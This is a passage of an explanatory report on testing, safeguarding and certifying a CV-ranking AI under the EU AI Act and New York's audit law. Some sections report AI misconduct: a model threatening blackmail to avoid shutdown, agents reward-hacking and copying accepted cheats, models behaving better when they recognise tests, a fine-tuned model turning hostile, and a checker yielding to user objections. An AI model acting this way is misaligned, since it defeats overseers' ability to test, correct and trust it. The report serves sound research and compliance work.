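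| Keep a fixed version | Until the company retrains it | Until the supplier changes or withdraws it |
| Limit the possible uses | The model can only score applications | The model can attempt almost any task involving text |
| Read the logs | Has all of them | Has its own requests and the answers, but typically not the supplier's logs |

If the supplier can change the model at any time, the company's test results can become out of date without warning. The company can watch for changes by running the same 1,000 saved CVs through the model every night. If an update changes the outcome for 0.5% of CVs at random, this check has a 99% chance of catching it. But if the update changes the outcome for only one in ten CVs from people over 60, and the saved set contains ten CVs from that group, the check has a 35% chance of missing it. Language models can also score the same CV differently on different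 runs, so the company first has to measure this normal variation.

A model that the company downloads and runs itself avoids some of these problems. It stays the same until the company changes it, and the company can alter its internal calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did to reduce racial and gender bias. The company still can't fix the original training, and it may get less documentation. For a hiring tool, a slightly weaker model that doesn't change without warning may well be the better choice.

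### What the builder can still do

The company can limit the model to extracting facts from CVs and have a separate scorer rank the applicants, as suggested earlier to defend against hidden instructions. If the company trains the scorer itself, it regains control of the training data and weights for the part that ranks applicants. It can also test the model's part by comparing the extracted facts with the CVs. However, an unusual career may not fit the fixed fields the model fills in.

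A builder can also **ground** the model by supplying documents and requiring it to answer from them instead of from what it learned in training. This reduces invented answers but doesn't eliminate them. In 2025 Stanford researchers published a test of commercial legal research tools that look up sources before they answer. The tools made false statements or cited sources that didn't support their claims on 17% to 33% of about 200 questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the lookup. The tests took place in 2024, and newer models probably do better.

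For the ranker, the company could make the model quote the line of the CV that supports each fact. Ordinary software can check that the line appears in the CV, but not whether "managed a team budget" means the applicant managed a team.

**Fine-tuning.** Further training can teach a model the company's format and standards, but it can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. In a 2025 experiment on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, selected because they showed the effect well. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of them, while the original model gave none. Few companies would train on such data, but past hiring decisions also contain examples of bad conduct, so a company that fine-tunes on them should test more than the accuracy of the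 scores.

**Filters.** Software can remove names and photographs from a CV before the model processes it, and reject any answer that is not a number from 0 to 100. These filters work well because their rules are exact. Filters that must recognise disguised attacks are much less reliable, as the tests of defences against hidden instructions showed.

**Limits on permissions.** The company can also restrict which files, tools and accounts the model can reach. The strongest restrictions do not depend on the model's judgement. For example, a ranker without access to an email account cannot email applicants, even if it disregards an instruction not to. In 2025 researchers from Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL, a system that separates planning a task from reading untrusted text and uses ordinary software to control where data may go. On one benchmark, it solved 77% of the tasks with a security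 guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system without one. Nannini and colleagues likewise want builders to enforce permissions outside the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that somebody is testing it. Gardhouse and colleagues write that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. The 2025 study they cite measured whether models can distinguish test transcripts from real ones, but not whether they behave differently as a result. The best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

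Developers report on the problem in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes early trials by Apollo Research, an outside tester. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output included so many remarks about being tested that Apollo thought the trials were little evidence either way and gave no formal assessment.

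A tester can at least take such remarks into account, but that may become harder because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester therefore can't conclude that a new model recognises fewer tests than the old one just because it mentions them less often.

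For example, suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake in 2% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and never makes the mistake in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%. If a company requires 598 trials without the mistake to show a rate below 0.5%, the model would pass about 30% of the time. It would almost never pass if it made the mistake as often in tests as in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 0.2% rate more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 2% rate.

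The ranker is less likely than most systems to behave differently when tested. If the company tests it on real past CVs, sent one at a time in the usual format, the model has few clues that it is being tested. Invented pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name are easier to recognise as a test, since researchers have published many such experiments. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps between groups once they added realistic details about the employer. The model may have recognised the simpler version as a test, though the details could also have affected the scores directly.

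### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent plans a task, uses tools such as email or a web browser, and adjusts its plan based on the results, with little human involvement between steps. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Nannini and colleagues describe a typical recruitment agent, which screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews, drafts rejection emails and conducts first interviews by chat. They classify it as high-risk.

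The intended purpose of such an agent is clear enough, but the steps it will take are not. Suppose an employer tells an agent to fill a vacancy and gives it eight tools. If it takes ten steps and can use any tool at each, there are 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, possible sequences of tools. In one of them, the agent might search for an applicant's name online, find a photograph from a baby shower, and rank her lower. With three tools and five steps, there would be only 243 sequences, and the company could leave out the web browser.

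Foreseeable misuse is also an awkward concept here, because an agent can cause harm when nobody misuses it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude read in the emails that managers planned to shut it down and, without being instructed to use blackmail, threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Article 9 still covers such behaviour, because it applies to intended use as well as misuse. Now that this and similar experiments have been published, a provider would struggle to call the general danger unforeseeable, even if it could not predict exactly what an agent would do.

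Legal scholars disagree about how badly the Act fits agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose a "foundational flaw", because agents generate new ways to reach a goal while they run. It also argues that the division between provider and deployer stops working when an agent combines parts from many firms. Gardhouse and colleagues focus more on measurement. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes there is a standard for a correct answer, and many tasks people give agents have no such standard. They also doubt that regulators can oversee agents effectively with only occasional checks.

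Nannini and colleagues think the Act's definitions do cover agents, and they focus on what providers should do. In their view, a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is a sensible replacement for a list of uses, but it works only if the provider also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools. If an agent can browse the web or write and run its own code, the provider cannot list every action it might take.

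They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent might keep notes on past vacancies and consult them for new ones. After a year it may rank applicants quite differently, although nobody has changed its code, and the provider cannot tell whether this amounts to a substantial modification. The provider could avoid much of the problem by saving each version of the notes, or by deleting them after every vacancy, though the agent would then learn less.

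Nannini and colleagues found in April 2026 that the Commission's AI Office had still not published guidance specifically on agents. They also cite a report in which the Future Society, a think tank, predicted that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The draft risk management standard does at least require providers to consider how autonomous a system is.

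### Cheating that spreads among agents

Many products now use several agents that share their work, and testing one agent alone can give a misleading result. The best evidence comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

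Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

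A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. All agents in this experiment had a shared record, so the first column is not the rate for agents working alone.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6-luna's high starting rate of cheating seems to come partly from one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 cheated when they didn't. A builder could easily write such a sentence without noticing any danger.

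Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, Vaid used another AI model as an output filter to review the code. It wrongly approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a test of the filter alone would have given it a score of over 99%. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated as well.

Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the file marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

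The same thing could happen in hiring. Suppose several agents prepare shortlists, and an automatic check accepts a list only if everyone on it has ten years' experience with a program released five years ago. An honest agent would report that no one can meet this requirement. Another might write "ten years" in every applicant's file, and once the check accepted its list, the other agents could copy it.

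It is uncertain whether they would, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the sessions used GPT-5.6-luna. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

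The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, so builders have good reason to compare models before choosing one. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking is not permanent. The problems also came from a public benchmark, so a model might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

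Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. Bad behaviour seems to have spread this way, but the foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Reading a model's internal activity

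If a model's answers and written reasoning are unreliable evidence, testers can try to examine the calculations that produce them, an approach called interpretability. One simple tool is a probe, a small program that learns to detect a particular idea in the model's internal numbers. Vaid trained one on Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable model, to detect the idea that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model averaged 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. This fits the theory that acceptance works as permission, but the plausible ranges for the two averages overlap.

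The method can also help with evaluation awareness. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* names Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns inside the model linked to the idea of being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its earlier good behaviour had probably depended on recognising that it was being tested.

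Researchers once hoped to go further and explain everything a model does. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from that goal to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later, giving priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but researchers are making better progress at translating its internal activity into ordinary text. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products already use such tools, though its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

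For the company with the ranker, access is a bigger obstacle than reliability. A customer who rents a model over the internet normally sees only its answers, so only the supplier can run these tools. The supplier will look for the dangers that worry it most, such as cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. It probably won't check whether the model has inferred a pregnancy from a gap in a CV. The company could ask for such a check under Article 25(4), which mentions "technical access", but the supplier might well dispute that it is necessary. If the company used a downloaded model, it could train its own probe to detect when the model infers a pregnancy, and run it on every CV. It would then have to test the probe on CVs where it already knows what the model has inferred.

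## Can anyone check that the risks have been reduced, and what have checks found?

Outsiders can check a lot about a system if they have access to it. But for most uses listed in Annex III, including the applicant ranker, the AI Act leaves the pre-sale check to the company that built the system. Published checks so far have mostly confirmed that documents and procedures exist. Closer examinations have found faults that the documents did not show.

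### Who checks what

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the Act follows the EU's product safety laws rather than relying on a public authority to evaluate and authorise high-risk systems, as happens with medicines. The provider puts the system through a conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

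Article 43 determines whether the provider carries out the assessment itself, under Annex VI of the Act, or a notified body does, under Annex VII. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out these assessments.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and exam software | The provider |
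| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own law |

For the ranker, the company therefore checks its own work. It verifies that its quality management system (its procedures for design, testing, documentation and correction) meets Article 17. It compares its technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems. Then it confirms that the ranker's design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the results before the first sale, but an authority can demand the documentation later. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

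A notified body would do more. It audits the quality management system, reviews the technical documentation and can examine the training and test data. It can also run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the provider has to apply to renew it.

The product route does not always involve an outside body, because some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards throughout. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that manufacturers can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI. They also let notified bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin,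 so it mainly helps manufacturers who apply early.

There are practical reasons to let most providers check their own systems. Member states were late in setting up their conformity assessment frameworks, according to the preamble. The engineers who built a system also usually know its weak points better than an outside assessor would, although they work for a company that wants to sell it. The Act allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other Annex III areas later, without a new law.

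A company that wants an official opinion sooner can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests its system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Ahern doubts that many companies will want to. The sandbox can't relax the rules, some firms will worry about confidentiality, and a company that finishes the programme still gets no presumption of conformity.

### What a presumption of conformity is worth

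A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this shifts the burden of proof but does not remove the duty to comply. If the company behind the ranker followed a standard, it could point to a method that others have already judged adequate, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. Otherwise, the company would have to defend its own risk management method in detail.

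In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. The Act uses the weaker word "presumed", which leaves room for contrary evidence. If an authority found that the ranker still marked down career breaks, the company could hardly defend itself by saying it had followed the risk management standard.

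The presumption starts only when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also limits it to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider follows. A company that followed a standard on logging would still have to prove by other means that its ranker was accurate.

Certificates under other standards don't establish compliance with the Act. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, published in December 2023. But Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. An employer who sees such a certificate in the ranker's sales brochure learns something about how the company is managed, but very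 little about the ranker.

### Late standards

The Commission first asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, then by the end of August. They missed both dates. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including one allowing them to publish a late standard without the usual final vote if national members had approved it at the previous stage. The EU's legislators later said the delay was one reason complying with the Act had become a heavier burden than expected.

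The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". It sets out how AI providers in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

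This helps the company with Article 17, but not with Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the ranker itself. The standards for those articles were still drafts in mid-2026, including the ones on risk management, cybersecurity and logging (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). The logging and cybersecurity standards are due to be published in the first half of 2027. Even if they are published on time, the Commission still has to review and cite them before the duties begin for the ranker on 2 December 2027.

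The delay matters most for biometric systems. A provider of emotion recognition software can assess its own system only if it has applied standards that cover all the requirements for that system. Until the Commission cites those standards, or adopts specifications of its own, the provider needs a notified body to do the assessment.

Critics also object to how the standards bodies work. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the 143 members it had identified on the AI standards committee represented companies or consultancies. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the issue of openness on 27 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to act on how the responsible organisations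 develop these standards.

Her request matters because the draft standard on risk management lets companies set their own limits for acceptable risk, and an outsider would currently struggle to find out whether independent experts or the companies proposed that clause. Publishing who took part and what they proposed would let other people see that expertise in fundamental rights was missing, though it would not supply that expertise.

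### Checking the process or the product

EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, so an assessor can confirm that a provider follows it without learning whether any particular system is safe. The two makers of recruitment software described earlier, with limits of 25 and 500 lost interviews a year, could both pass if each wrote down its limit, tested against it, recorded the result and had a manager sign it.

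Bisconti and Galisai accept that no general standard can set one error limit for every use. But an assessor can ask the makers of very different products how they identified hazards, which measure addresses each hazard, and which test shows that the measure works. The general standard would set these questions and the form of the evidence, and separate standards for each sector would set the numerical limits. A standard for clinical software, for example, might set the minimum share of sick patients that the software must detect.

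They also address the practical objection that an assessor who repeats a test on an AI system may get a different answer. They would require stable measurements instead of identical outputs. If the company reports that the ranker finds 60% of qualified applicants, give or take three points, and an assessor's three runs give 58%, 61% and 60%, the claim holds even though individual scores changed. The provider would collect such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence, and update the case whenever it retrained the system.

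This answer works well for medical devices, which already have sector standards and specialised assessors. It is less convincing for hiring, because no EU product law covers recruitment software. It isn't obvious who would set numerical limits for a ranker or have the authority to make companies accept them. Until somebody does, the company with the higher ceiling can truthfully say that it follows the process. Outside review of the product can also fail, and some AI medical devices have been recalled after American regulators authorised them.

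### Sixty-six checks and thirteen tests

If standards don't yet tell an assessor what to check, researchers can try to work it out from the law. Buscemi and colleagues grouped the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings, divided these into 48 smaller requirements, and matched them with 66 checks. They took the checks from international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers. Counting how many of the 66 are controls and how many are tests of behaviour gives this result:

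| Heading | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Society and environment | 2 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

Four-fifths of the checks are controls. Under risk management, the only test is monitoring after the system is sold, and none of the nine checks measures whether a safeguard has made a harm less common.

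Several of the 13 tests are also weaker than the label suggests, because they check only whether the provider has tested something, not the result. For fairness, the assessor verifies that the provider applies fairness metrics to protected groups. The original ranker, which invited 67% of qualified men and 50% of qualified women, would pass once the company had calculated those two percentages. An assessor who used the list as it stands would mostly be reading documents. Buscemi and colleagues describe the list as a shared reference that others should extend, so the missing limits on acceptable results are more a gap for sector experts to fill than a mistake.

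They tried the list on software that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. The software learns what normal traffic between a vehicle's electronic parts looks like and flags anything suspicious. The list led to a useful inventory. Engineers can override the software, and detections with low confidence go to a person. The software was tested with simulated heavy traffic and artificial attacks, some of which tampered with the messages that keep the vehicle's clocks in step. Under the entry on data, developers should record known gaps, such as having few examples of rare attacks that exploit timing.

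The case study does not report how many attacks the software caught or how often it raised a false alarm. Some entries describe finished work, while others are instructions, for example to make sure the software falls back on simpler rules if the model fails. So the exercise shows that engineers can use the list to organise evidence, but not whether the vehicles are safer.

Buscemi and colleagues treat the software as high-risk under the Act, but road vehicles belong to a group of products whose AI is, according to the 2026 preamble, "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act. Vehicle law is supposed to adopt matching requirements later. Scania would then follow the vehicle approval procedure instead of either of the Act's two routes.

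### A system certified by its builders

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a small Austrian project that assessed software for recognising emotions in faces. The software is part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The team had to produce numbers as well as documents. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which covers six subjects: fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection.

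The original software was no longer maintained, so the team first rebuilt it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time, roughly what the old documentation had led them to expect. Its average confidence in its answers was 27%, close to the 25% it would have if it gave all four emotions equal probability.

They also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

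entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy across four answers is highest, at ln 4 or about 1.386, when each answer has a probability of 25%. The model scored 1.38, so it was giving all four answers nearly equal probabilities, which the accuracy figure could not show.

The pictures also came without any record of the subjects' age, sex or ethnicity, so the team could not compare groups. They used another program to estimate these details and found that most of the faces were white and middle-aged.

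The team then built a larger model, added a third set of pictures, and trained the model on copies altered to simulate poor lighting, blur and head coverings.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for the best- and worst-served ethnic groups | Not measured | About 70% and 62% |
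| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 46% |

The improvement is probably real, although the first row is not a strict comparison because the team changed both the model and the mix of pictures. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy was above their minimum of 60%, and they judged the gaps between women and men and between ethnic groups acceptable.

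The new model went from being far too unsure to being too sure, with an average confidence about 11 points higher than its accuracy. A viewer might not mind, but a person supervising a system with higher stakes could trust it too much. The ethnic and age groups are also a program's guesses, and wrong guesses usually make gaps between groups look smaller than they are.

The result for older people is harder to defend. At 46%, the model does worse for them than the original did for everyone, and it falls well below the 60% minimum. The team could not find more pictures of people over 70, and argued that this group was not the installation's main audience but that the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses. That is reasonable for an art project, and they reported it openly. It also shows how much freedom a self-assessor has, since the same people built the model,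 set the limits, found the failure and decided that it was acceptable for this use.

They left four of the six subjects unassessed for lack of time, including data protection and safety. The certificate also has no legal force, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and completing it is not a conformity assessment. The exercise was still worth doing, because nobody would otherwise have known about the 27% or the 46%.

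### Software that checks compliance

Many small companies have no lawyer who knows the Act, and some use free online tools meant to check their compliance. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) searched for these tools the way a developer might. They found 45 and selected 12 that were public, popular and based on the final Act. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as a model's documentation or benchmark results. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

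The researchers wrote six test cases, one of them a provider of software that screens CVs. They entered all six into the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 tools covered.

Ten tools covered whether a system is high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered none of those articles. A company could therefore learn in a few minutes that its ranker is high-risk, but learn almost nothing about testing data for bias or designing human oversight. This is partly because several of the tools are meant only to classify systems.

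The advice was often vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely", and the rate was 83% for the European Commission's own tool. The rate is between 13% and 23% in the collections of scientific writing that researchers use to study hedging. Some caution is appropriate because the answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports seldom identified the missing fact or explained how it would change the answer. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 gave the user nothing specific to do.

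Tao and colleagues did not calculate how often the tools were wrong, because they did not think they could establish a correct legal answer for every case. They did find individual errors. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when running on the older model GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its classification of a system from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The new answer was better, but a tool that changes its answer when users object is a poor check on a company that wants a favorable one.

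None of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A company that misread a question, by mistake or on purpose, would still get a report based on false information.

Newer tools read a company's documents instead of relying on its answers. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an open-source program that ranks CVs, much like the ranker. The tool classified the program as high-risk, and all five experts in the study agreed. It then wrote 126 requirements, each with a reference to the Act. The experts rated a sample of 37 requirements for this program and a medical imaging program, and a majority judged nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific.

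That is a much better result than the questionnaires achieved, though the experts specialised in AI ethics and came from the researchers' own network. The tool looks for 44 facts but found only 6 in the CV program's documentation, and it never examines the program's code. So it can give a developer a good list of what to do, but it can't check whether the developer has done it. The researchers don't claim that it establishes legal compliance.

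### Mandatory audits in New York City

New York City has required outside checks of hiring software for longer than almost anywhere else. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants in advance that it uses the tool.

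The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, using the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose an employer uses the ranker and invites 68 of 600 men (11.3%) and 32 of 400 women (8%). The impact ratio for women is 8/11.3, or 0.71. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.71 ratio and keep using the ranker.

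The employer might not even have to publish that figure. For tools that give scores, the city's rules define the rate as the share of a group that scores above the median. If 300 of the 600 men and 200 of the 400 women score above it, the ratio of their rates is 1.0. The audit would not detect the difference between men and women near the top of the list, where the employer chooses whom to invite.

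Few employers have published any of the documents the law requires. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for them (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

This doesn't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may use them but consider themselves exempt, because the city's rules cover only tools whose output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer could say that its recruiters treat the ranker's score as one consideration among several, and an outsider couldn't disprove it. When an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or not covered by it, which is the problem the paper's title refers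 to.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department also relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, and she is least likely to know if the employer has not published the notice that the law requires.

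European authorities will have some advantages. They will be able to demand the ranker's technical documentation without waiting for a complaint, and an EU database should list the ranker. The Act also covers the ranker even if a recruiter makes the final decision. But a provider that wrongly decides its software is not a hiring tool will not register it, and an authority will have to search for it, much as the students in New York did.
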